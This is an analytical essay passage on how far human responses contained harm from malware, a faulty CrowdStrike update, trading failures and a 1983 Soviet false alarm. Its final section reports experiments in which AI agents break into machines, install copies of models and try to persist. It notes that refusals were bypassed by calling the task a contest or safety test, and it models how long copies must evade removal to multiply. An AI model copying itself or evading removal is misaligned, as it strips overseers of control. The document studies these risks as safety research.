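Nearly all of the 15 members whom the Rendon Group interviewed credited the blocking of domain names. They were judging their own work, but what happened with Srizbi supports their view, because its authors soon regained control once the blocking stopped. Version C complicates this explanation. Its machines could still receive updates from one another after April 2009, so Conficker's authors had a way to reach several hundred thousand computers, but they seem not to have used it. Some of the defenders said that a truly determined author would have found and exploited an error in their lists.

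*Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises a rival explanation by the journalist Mark Bowden, who relied on an article from a government journal with a very small readership. In Bowden's account, the worm's creators were probably Ukrainian criminals who wanted a platform for theft. The worm spread much further than they expected and drew so much attention from security experts that it became "too hot to use".

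The two explanations are broadly compatible. Blocking kept most of the network out of the authors' reach, and fear of arrest plausibly explains why they neglected the rest. On either explanation, people limited the damage. But fear affected only the authors, and the worm kept scanning for computers to infect after they had lost interest in it.

### The machines that stayed infected

The defenders did much worse at removing Conficker from machines it had already infected. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* estimated the network at well over 6 million machines a year after the uneventful April 1, and other estimates show that it shrank slowly.

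| When | Estimated infections |
|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million, version A (SRI, in the Rendon Group's history) |
| October 2009 | About 7 million, versions A to C (Piscitello) |
| November 2009 | 5 to 13 million, versions A and B only (the Rendon Group) |
| April 2010 | Well over 6 million (Dark Reading) |
| September 2014 | Nearly 1 million (Asghari and colleagues) |
| 2019 | Up to 500,000 (Bekker) |

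These figures are rough. Defenders counted infections by pointing the registered names at their own servers and recording which internet addresses connected, but one machine may use many addresses. In Germany a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, so a week's count could include the same computer seven times. To reduce this problem, Asghari and colleagues counted addresses hour by hour, which misses machines that are switched off but allows a fair comparison over time.

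Researchers found that in most countries Conficker kept growing until about the end of 2010, nearly two years after its authors lost control of most of it. The authors needed the domain names to send it orders, but the worm could spread without orders. Its growth seems to have ended when it ran out of vulnerable machines to infect. After that, infections fell by a steady percentage each year, 37 per cent in the median country, so they took about a year and a half to halve. The researchers thought this was even slower than the rate at which people were replacing their old Windows XP computers.

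In late 2011, six countries had national centres, set up by governments and industry groups, that offered free removal tools and telephone support to help people clean their machines. Finland had a similar arrangement. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries than elsewhere. Countries with less developed computer infrastructure and more unlicensed software had higher peaks of infection, probably in part because people with pirated copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates.

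One possible reason for the centres' poor results is that the Working Group had already cut the network off from its authors, so an internet provider could reasonably decide that an infected customer was not worth a telephone call. The researchers think this was a mistake. About 15 per cent of the addresses with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker. (Comparing the two lists day by day gives 6 per cent, still a large overlap for two infections that each affected a small share of users.) Nobody is looking after a machine that has had Conficker for years, and other attackers can get into it too.

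It also meant that the blocking had to continue for as long as millions of machines kept contacting those domain names for instructions. The members of the group were mostly volunteers with other jobs, and many told the Rendon Group they wished they had prepared for a longer effort. Some national registries later said they would stop blocking version C's names.

### Botnets in 2025

Botnets have since moved to other hijacked devices, such as internet-connected television boxes, and have grown much larger. In July 2025 Google told an American court that it had dismantled a botnet that had grown from 74,000 Android television devices in 2023 to more than 10 million, according to Jacobs in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*. If that growth took two years, the botnet doubled about every three and a half months. A response that takes weeks is fast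 compared with that growth, so slow responses alone do not explain the botnet's size. Its operators used it to fake clicks on advertisements, which a television's owner has little reason to notice.

If defenders remove an attacker but leave the weakness in place, other attackers can exploit it, as happened after a takedown in August 2025. American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old Oregon man with using a botnet to knock the social network X offline, and the authorities dismantled the network. As many as 95,000 devices were left without a controller but still had the flaws that had let him in. Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, saw rival criminals rush to seize them. More than a quarter ended up in a rival botnet, Aisuru, which criminals then used to launch some of the largest attacks on record, in which thousands of devices flood a target with traffic until it fails.

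Conficker's machines had been harder for a rival to take over through the worm itself, because the worm accepted only updates that its authors had signed. The devices freed in 2025 had no such protection. The takedown was a success for the man's victims, but it did little to reduce the number of devices available for attacks, and it may have left some of them under the control of someone more dangerous. To prevent that, defenders would have had to repair or disconnect tens of thousands of devices in other people's homes and offices before rivals reached them.

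## NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage, where the damage came before the response

Slammer and Conficker had to break into every machine they infected, but a software update does not, because the machine's owner has already agreed to install whatever the supplier sends. In June 2017 attackers used a supplier's updates to spread NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of its customers' computers by sending them a faulty file.

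### NotPetya's route through accounting software

According to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, based on an examination of the maker's servers, 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses had M.E.Doc, a program for dealing with the tax authorities. Attackers hid a backdoor, a concealed way to give a machine orders, in the M.E.Doc updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. The backdoor checked M.E.Doc's own update server for commands every two minutes. It also sent back each company's official registration number, so the attackers knew whose machines they controlled. The security firm ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have built the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code (*Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor*, 2017).

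On the morning of 27 June the attackers logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen password and redirected its traffic to their own machine. The redirection lasted from 09:12 to 12:31 UTC, and Cisco Talos saw no new organisation infected outside those hours. The attackers ended the redirection themselves by restoring the server's original settings, and the authorities seized the company's servers only afterwards, as Dark Reading's *Updates to NotPetya Lead to Server Seizure at Ukrainian Software Firm* reports.

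Once inside a company, NotPetya spread with two existing tools (Columbia SIPA, 2022). EternalBlue, stolen from the US National Security Agency, exploited the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used six weeks earlier. Mimikatz, which a French researcher wrote in 2011, reads login credentials from a computer's memory. With both tools, NotPetya could take passwords from an unpatched machine and use them to log in to patched ones (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). A company that had responded sensibly to WannaCry could therefore still lose its whole network.

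NotPetya was meant to destroy data. It displayed a ransom demand, but its creators had kept no record of the decryption codes, so they could not have restored anyone's files. Meyer (2018) reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* that the American and British governments blamed Russia.

Ukraine's police confirmed that NotPetya affected more than 2,000 companies in the country. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine that it hit directly.

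| Company | Reported cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines |
| FedEx | $400 million | Customers of its TNT Express unit still faced delays six weeks later |
| Maersk | $300 million | Handled most of its business by hand |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Disrupted logistics; $84 million went on restoring networks |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
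| Nuance | $92 million | Disruption to its dictation service for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Some sites had no email for days |
| WPP | $15 million | Less damage, because its systems were not fully integrated |

These add up to about $1.8 billion. The researchers estimated that the eight companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion because they could not get what they had ordered.

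People usually quote a total of $10 billion. *NotPetya Malware Attack* (Shields, 2022), a student's term paper, credits this estimate to the White House. The eight companies and their customers lost $9.1 billion, and that sum leaves out Ukrainian firms, unlisted companies, hospitals and government agencies, so the $10 billion is best treated as a rough figure that may be too low.

### Seven minutes at Maersk

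Maersk, the Danish shipping company, ran M.E.Doc on a server that it was about to move to the cloud. The day before the attack, an administrator with authority over the company's Windows network logged on to that server to take an inventory, which left a credential there for NotPetya to steal. Adam Banks, Maersk's head of technology at the time, told Computer Weekly that the program infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes and then "basically ran out of things to infect".

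Banks decided to shut down the network. The shutdown took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), at least fifty times as long as the infection. In the Copenhagen office, 8 of 3,492 computers still worked.

The worst loss was Active Directory, the database that controls who may log in to what on a Windows network. Maersk kept copies in many places, but they were all connected, and NotPetya destroyed every one except a copy in Lagos, Nigeria, where a power cut had taken the server offline. Staff removed the drive and flew it out on the company jet. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms* reports that restoring the directory still took nine days, which Maersk's security chief called not good enough. Banks thinks the Lagos copy saved up to four weeks. The slow shutdown may have helped, because the infected network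 was already down when power returned in Lagos, so the server could not rejoin it.

Supply Chain Dive reports that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, a job that its chairman said would normally take at least six months. Its chief executive told investors that business was normal again after two weeks and that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) reports that Maersk's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July. Banks says the company needed three months to get fully back online. He puts the cost at $700 million before any lost revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the $300 million that Maersk reported at the time.

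### The CrowdStrike file

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. That part loads early during startup so that it is running before any malicious program. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small configuration files that describe new kinds of attack to look for.

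CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in one of these, Channel File 291. The file's format had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, in tests and in the first four releases, so Falcon didn't need the missing value. On 19 July 2024 a new version of the file did require it. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached memory it could not use, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's own checking software had approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

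CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, more than a hundred times as many machines as researchers counted for Slammer. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the company's customers run many critical services. The outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026).

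A machine that had crashed often could not download the corrected file, because it crashed again each time it started. Some machines downloaded it after a restart, and CrowdStrike advised plugging them into a wired network, which connects sooner than Wi-Fi. On the rest, somebody had to delete the faulty file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted they might first have to find its recovery key. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), automated repair methods became available on 22 July.

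By 24 July the number of Windows machines online with Falcon had recovered to more than 97 per cent of its level before the update, and by 29 July to about 99 per cent, which is within the normal weekly variation. The 24 July figure includes machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still down that day must have been higher than 3 per cent.

### Damage before and after the response

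Let h(t) be the damage that a system would do per hour if nobody opposed it, and T the response time. Without any response, the total is

D = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt + ∫ₜ₌ᵀ^∞ h(t) dt.

Countermeasures can reduce the damage that would otherwise happen after they take effect, but not the damage done before then.

Maersk's response prevented almost no damage, at least to its Windows machines. CrowdStrike's probably prevented a lot. The faulty file went out just after midnight in New York and early in the morning in western Europe, when many office computers were switched off. If CrowdStrike hadn't withdrawn it, those computers would have received it when people arrived at work. CrowdStrike doesn't estimate how many machines this spared, but the withdrawal may well have prevented an outage several times the size. Although the company that caused the problem responded quickly and effectively, 8.5 million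 machines still went down.

This split does not cover repair. An airline loses more money for every hour that its computers stay down, so the cost depends both on how many machines fail and on how long each stays out of use. Countermeasures limit the number of machines and repair shortens the time. In these two events the number was settled within minutes or hours, whereas repairs took days or weeks, so much of what people could still save depended on repair. (The next section turns to harm that nobody can repair.)

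Slowing the harm in advance also reduces the first term. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, beginning with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the configuration files, because they were meant to keep up with attackers, but it has done so since the outage. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of the machines first and waited to see what happened, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 machines. Staging makes sudden harm gradual, as the argument's first premise requires, but it also makes protection against real attacks somewhat slower.

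A staged rollout would not have stopped NotPetya. For ten weeks the backdoor in M.E.Doc did nothing that a user would notice, so it would probably have passed every stage. Those ten weeks were the defenders' best opportunity to prevent the attack, but nobody found the backdoor.

### A privileged position in place of intelligence

The CrowdStrike file was a list of patterns, not a program. It had no goal, could not copy itself, and could not have reacted to anything the defenders did. It crashed 8.5 million machines because their owners had, for good reasons, given CrowdStrike a direct connection to them, let it send files that were accepted without anyone's approval, and allowed the software that read those files to run in the most sensitive part of the system.

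NotPetya is a less pure example of an unintelligent system causing damage, because its human authors spent months on the operation. Like Conficker's authors, they did the planning that their program could not do. But nobody seems to have planned what happened at Maersk. NotPetya used the passwords it found in memory, and one of them happened to belong to an administrator with authority over the whole network, a credential that a skilled intruder might work for weeks to obtain.

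A system with little intelligence can therefore do more than local harm. In the first minutes, the damage depends on how many machines the system can reach and what it can do to them. An intelligent system could scheme to get that access, but an unintelligent one may get it by luck, by theft or because people grant it.

A defender of the argument could answer that such privileged positions are few, that their owners guard them, and that each is also a chokepoint where defenders can intervene. CrowdStrike stopped its file with a single action. Even the NotPetya attackers, as Cisco Talos notes, gave up their access to most Ukrainian businesses by revealing it in the attack. A weak system in a privileged position can do a great deal of damage once, but it lacks the planning needed to hold the position afterwards. This is a good answer, but how much it reassures depends on how much damage a single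 incident can do.

### Why the losses were not greater

Both events ended, and people restored most of the systems. Even if NotPetya cost twice the usual estimate, that would be only about 0.025 per cent of world economic output in 2017. Neither event came near to threatening civilisation, and people who trust in human countermeasures can fairly cite both. But countermeasures in the strict sense are only part of the reason the damage was limited.

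Maersk's staff deserve a great deal of credit for the recovery. They worked twenty-hour days and improvised on paper, so business volume fell by only 20 per cent while the company had almost no working IT. But they also relied on what NotPetya had left intact. It attacked Windows, so the backups on Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and central storage survived, although the index to them was on an infected server. The ships sailed normally throughout. The one surviving copy of the directory was spared by chance, because of a power cut.

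Separation between systems also limited the losses. WPP, the advertising company, lost only $15 million because it happened not to have finished joining its networks together. Among the customers of the affected companies, Crosignani and colleagues found that the losses fell mainly on those with few alternative suppliers. CrowdStrike's file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and more than 99 per cent of Windows machines escaped too, in most cases presumably because their owners had never installed Falcon.

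The nature of the fault mattered most in the CrowdStrike outage. The file crashed computers but left their contents intact, so deleting it was enough to repair them. If it had also wiped the disks, the 8.5 million machines would have needed rebuilding, about 170 times as many as Maersk rebuilt. Maersk relied on outside help. Banks says that 10,000 people from IBM and the consultancy Deloitte joined his own 2,000 (although Deloitte's *UK Impact Report* describes a team of just over 130), and he borrowed cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya had not touched. He could not buy enough USB sticks to carry the new software to his offices. If 170 times as many computers had been wiped at once, there would have been far fewer unaffected companies to borrow from.

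## Trading failures and a false nuclear alarm, where the safeguards had to exist beforehand

Maersk lost a lot of money, but it could rebuild its computers. Some harm on a stock exchange is even easier to undo, because a trade is at first only an entry in the exchange's records, which the exchange can cancel. But trading programs act faster than people can follow, so exchanges have built automatic brakes. One such brake worked in 2010, but the broker Knight Capital had nothing like it in its order system in 2012. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and nobody could have cancelled or interrupted the harm from a nuclear response.

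### The crash of 6 May 2010

By 2:30 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010, American share prices had fallen by about 2.5 per cent amid worries about government debt in Europe. Two minutes later a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trades on a CME Group exchange in Chicago.

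The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the agencies that regulate American futures and shares, explains how this order helped to cause a crash. The program had to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were hardly any more buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas the same investor had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts using people and programs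 that took account of price.

Share indices were already down more than 4 per cent on the day when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. Duffy (2010), CME Group's chairman, told the US Senate that at 2:45:28 p.m. the E-Mini fell 12.75 points, a little over 1 per cent, in about half a second. The drop triggered stop logic, which halts trading when the next sales could start a cascade. The exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

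CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter and change orders, and so led to the rally that restored the market. The company was praising its own product, but the regulators' timeline supports it, since the fall stopped at the pause. Five seconds is too short for people to work out what is happening but long enough for programs to place a great many new orders. The brake also didn't depend on anyone's finding the cause, which people went on disputing for years. (American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016.)

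The brake covered only the futures exchange. The stock market had a market-wide brake, but it required a fall of at least 10 per cent, and prices never fell quite that far. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved strangely. This protected each firm but also removed buyers, so some orders to sell met only stub quotes, placeholder bids of as little as a penny that dealers never expected anyone to accept. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by three o'clock.

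The exchanges then cancelled the worst trades. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports that they cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, all at least 60 per cent away from a reference price. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who had sold it for $17 did not. The exchanges had no clearly defined standard for choosing that cutoff, and the SEC complained that traders could not see how they had chosen it. But they needed a cutoff, because cancelling a trade restores the seller's loss by taking away the buyer's bargain, and the buyer may already have sold the shares to somebody else.

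Regulators and exchanges afterwards agreed clearer rules for cancelling trades, and the SEC approved a ban on stub quotes. They also began pausing trading in individual shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. It had written new code for a scheme for small investors that the New York Stock Exchange was opening on 1 August 2012. The code went into Knight's router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against the firm, traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

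Power Peg once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. Knight's 2012 code then reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had formerly switched Power Peg on. This would have been harmless if Knight had removed Power Peg from all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked his work. Knight had installed the code in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its files, but this did not help because the fault could appear only when orders with the flag began to arrive on 1 August.

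When the market opened, the eighth server started filling customers' orders and kept trading after they were filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

That comes to about $10.2 million a minute. At a constant rate, a cut-off after one minute would have saved Knight about $450 million, or 98 per cent of the loss, and a cut-off after five minutes would still have saved $409 million. The actual loss came from the positions Knight held at the end, and nobody knows how much of it the first minute caused. It was probably less than a forty-fifth, because a firm that keeps buying the same share pushes up the price it pays, so later purchases tend to lose more than early ones.

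Knight had a limit that might have helped, a $2 million ceiling on the account where it booked trades that it could not match to an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, and at that rate they would have passed the ceiling in less than a second. But no software enforced the ceiling. The monitoring program did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

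Knight's staff had enough time to contain the failure, whereas Slammer had spread too fast for people to contain. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned an error called "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing. They could have disconnected the router at any moment, but the technology team left it trading while searching for the fault. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and Power Peg started up on those as well.

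So people noticed the harm early and had the means to stop it, as the argument's second and third premises require, and the firm still lost $460 million. What it lacked was a decision made in advance. The SEC says that Knight needed clear guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that, they did what engineers usually do, which is to look for the cause before switching off something that customers rely on. That is sensible when a fault costs little per minute. (Emergency stops for AI agents, which a later section covers, also need someone with the authority to use them.)

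American brokers were already legally required to have automatic limits. In November 2010, six months after the crash, the SEC had adopted its market access rule. The rule requires a broker's systems to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed a preset limit on the firm's capital, before they reach the market. After that point, the broker owns whatever it has bought. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but the reviewers had not considered that the router might malfunction. Ten months before the failure, another Knight system had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data, and Knight had fixed only that system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement of the rule.

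The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Rules adopted after the 2010 crash had made cancellation more predictable and less favorable to Knight.

### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko signalled that the United States had launched a ballistic missile, and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the satellite's sensors, and a program that should have filtered out such errors had failed, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command centre in a bunker outside Moscow, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command.

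Petrov decided that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: an American attack would have involved a barrage of missiles, he did not trust the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing. But Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided in less than five minutes, largely by guessing. By his own account in Maine's Sun Journal, he then called his superiors and told them firmly there was no attack.

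If the Soviet leaders had believed the warning and launched their own missiles, nobody could have reversed the decision. The people who fire a ballistic missile can't call it back, and in 1983 the United States had nothing in place to shoot it down. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to America, so people could easily have noticed the launch before the harm occurred, but they couldn't have prevented it. A countermeasure has to work before the harm becomes unavoidable, which here left only the minutes before a launch.

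The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* reports that people credit Petrov with preventing a mistaken retaliatory strike, though so much may not have depended on him. Peace Magazine notes that an alert had already gone automatically to the headquarters of the general staff, so his superiors did not learn of the warning from him alone. RallyPoint, a website for American soldiers and veterans, reproduces a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that nuclear retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim may well be true. If it is, the rule would have prevented a strike even if Petrov had believed his screen, because ground radar had detected no missiles. In either case the safeguard existed before the alarm, whether it was an officer who could use his judgment or a rule that one sensor was not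 enough.

American computers produced false warnings too. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes several from 1979 and 1980, some caused by tests and some by worn-out chips. Bomber and missile forces responded by taking steps towards readiness, but went no further.

A person between the system and the weapon does not always prevent harm. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people, even though there were also people between the radar and the missile. The Soviet forces claimed afterwards that they had taken the airliner for a military plane.

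When harm is irreversible, the safeguard has to work every time. Suppose, for illustration, that a check catches 99 of every 100 false alarms. Over 20 false alarms, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Adding an equally good check that fails for unrelated reasons lowers this to about 0.2 per cent. The ground radar was useful because sunlight on clouds could not cause the same error in it. A second satellite of the same design might have added much less.

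### Reversible and irreversible harm

The formula for damage in the previous section assumed that whatever a system does before the response stays done. To allow for repair, let ρ be the share of that damage that people can reverse. If the countermeasures work completely from time T onwards, the lasting damage is

D = (1 − ρ) ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt,

where h(t) now counts harm from the moment it becomes unavoidable. People can keep D small by reversing most of the harm or by stopping it early. For the worst trades of 6 May 2010, the exchanges made ρ equal to 1. Knight could reverse very little, but its losses built up over 45 minutes, so it could have kept them small by acting sooner. For a nuclear launch, ρ is zero and nearly all the harm becomes unavoidable at the start, so a quick response achieves almost nothing.

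People can therefore reasonably rely on responding afterwards when they can reverse the harm or stop it midway. Otherwise, they have to build in the limit before the system starts. Many harms are harder to reverse than a bad trade but easier than a nuclear war. For example, a company can replace a stolen password, but it can't make medical records private again once a thief has read them.

Built-in limits have drawbacks, which is one reason people leave them out. A brake that triggers by mistake stops legitimate trading. If Knight had disconnected its router for every odd-looking position, its customers would have gone elsewhere. An army that waits for a second sensor has less time to react to a real attack, and Soviet commanders in 1983 had some reason to fear one. These drawbacks are easier to accept when the harm is irreversible, because people can usually correct a false stop.

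### Who decides what a system can reach

Someone who trusts human countermeasures could accept all of this and still credit people, who put an officer between the satellites and the missiles and built the brake in Chicago. A weak system can do irreversible harm only if it has access to something dangerous, and it generally has that access because somebody connected it. On this view, deciding what to connect is itself a countermeasure. It may be the best one, since it works however fast the system is and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a failure.

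This reply correctly explains why a faulty satellite system did not start a war, but it defends a different argument from the original, which says that people will see a weak system doing harm and stop it. The people who decide what to connect have not yet seen any harm, so they have to imagine how the system might fail. Knight's reviewers had a legal duty to do this and overlooked the router. They also had little incentive to look hard, because the benefits of a connection are usually immediate and the failure may never happen. Power Peg, for example, sat on Knight's servers for nine years without costing the firm anything.

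The reply also depends on the assumption that a system can reach only what people have chosen to connect it to. The Soviet satellites and Knight's router were limited in this way, but NotPetya spread through Maersk with an administrator's stolen password.

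## Experiments on whether AI agents can copy themselves and survive removal

An AI agent that can break into computers may reach machines that nobody chose to connect it to. If it can install a copy of itself there, switching off the original no longer stops the agent. Self-replication means making a working copy on another machine, and that copy must be able to do the same. The Slammer worm did this with 376 bytes. A language model has to copy its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. These can take up more than 100 gigabytes, and the copy needs a machine with powerful graphics chips.

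Researchers have found that AI agents are quickly getting better at copying themselves when nobody interferes. There is much less evidence about whether the copies would survive once somebody began removing them.

### The separate skills

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the AI Security Institute, covers four abilities: getting hold of a model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and persistence (keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control). It has 20 families of tasks, such as opening an account with a cloud provider or getting weights past security measures. The agents worked in a sealed-off test environment, and the institute simulated outside services such as payment companies where it could.

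None of the seven models tested could do everything that self-replication requires. The best scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score, pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. It is a generous measure for this purpose, since a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of at least one success in ten independent attempts. An agent can fail nine times without being caught if nobody is watching, but any failure may give it away if somebody is.

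According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. But the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the top five models were still much better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to them, the skills that matter most for survival. The institute thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. It also warned that even a perfect score would not prove they could, because the benchmark tests the parts of replication separately.

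No defenders responded to what the agents did. Some tasks included obstacles, such as encrypted weights or an identity check, but these did not change when an agent got past them. One persistence task was to build a control system for a network of machines from a fixed specification, which tests engineering more than survival.

### Copying the whole system

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence from break-in to working copy for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Each agent started on one machine and was told to break into a second and install a complete copy of a model and its tools there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, could copy themselves because they are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Claude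 and GPT models run on their makers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well those models can break into a machine and install a model, and do not show that they can copy themselves.

| Model | Runs without a refusal / all runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 / 36 | 2 (6%) |
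| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 / 43 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 / 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 / 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 / 127 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 / 82 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 / 26 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 / 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 / 59 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 / 124 | 9 (19%) |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 7 per cent of its runs. But refusals offer little protection, because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test, and anyone with a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

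The researchers then started new runs from machines that an agent had set up, to see whether the copies could copy themselves. With the largest Qwen model, a copy produced another working copy in 10 of 114 runs (9 per cent), and at the next step the rate was 6 of 94 (6 per cent). The targets had different flaws at each step, so the lower rates do not necessarily mean that the copies were worse at the task. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes for each copy, with no human help after a single prompt. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

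Nobody defended the targets in any of these runs. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and none of the usual protections, such as intrusion-detection software. The targets also had suitable graphics chips and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The agents knew the target's name. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with the right chips would probably be the main obstacle to self-replication on the real internet.

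### Why growth is not survival

If nobody removes copies, their number can only rise, so an experiment without defenders can measure how quickly a system grows but not how long it lasts. The two are connected. Suppose that an attempt takes τ hours and succeeds with probability p, and that the average copy runs for L hours before somebody removes it. Each copy then makes on average

R = pL/τ

new copies, and the population grows only if R is greater than 1. If an attempt takes an hour and succeeds 19 per cent of the time, a copy has to last a little over five hours to replace itself. At 6 per cent, it has to last about 17 hours. Palisade's experiment provides estimates of p and τ, but L depends on the defenders.

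Air and colleagues argue that L would be long. A copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. With L at 240 hours, even a 6 per cent success rate gives an R of about 14, and the copies would multiply until they ran short of targets. Each copy would also carry its own weights and run without outside help, so defenders could not disable them all by cutting off one supplier.

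The ten-day figure may be a poor guide, however, because it covers intrusions in general. Many of those leave few traces, whereas an agent that moves 119 gigabytes and then occupies expensive chips is fairly conspicuous. The researchers answer that large transfers are routine on machines that run AI models, and that their agents would be harder to recognise because they moved the files and set up the copies differently each time. This is reasonable but untested, since nobody was trying to recognise them. The formula also treats L as fixed. Once defenders have found one copy, they know what to look for, so later copies should not last as long unless the agents learn to hide better.

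### Copies under repeated removal

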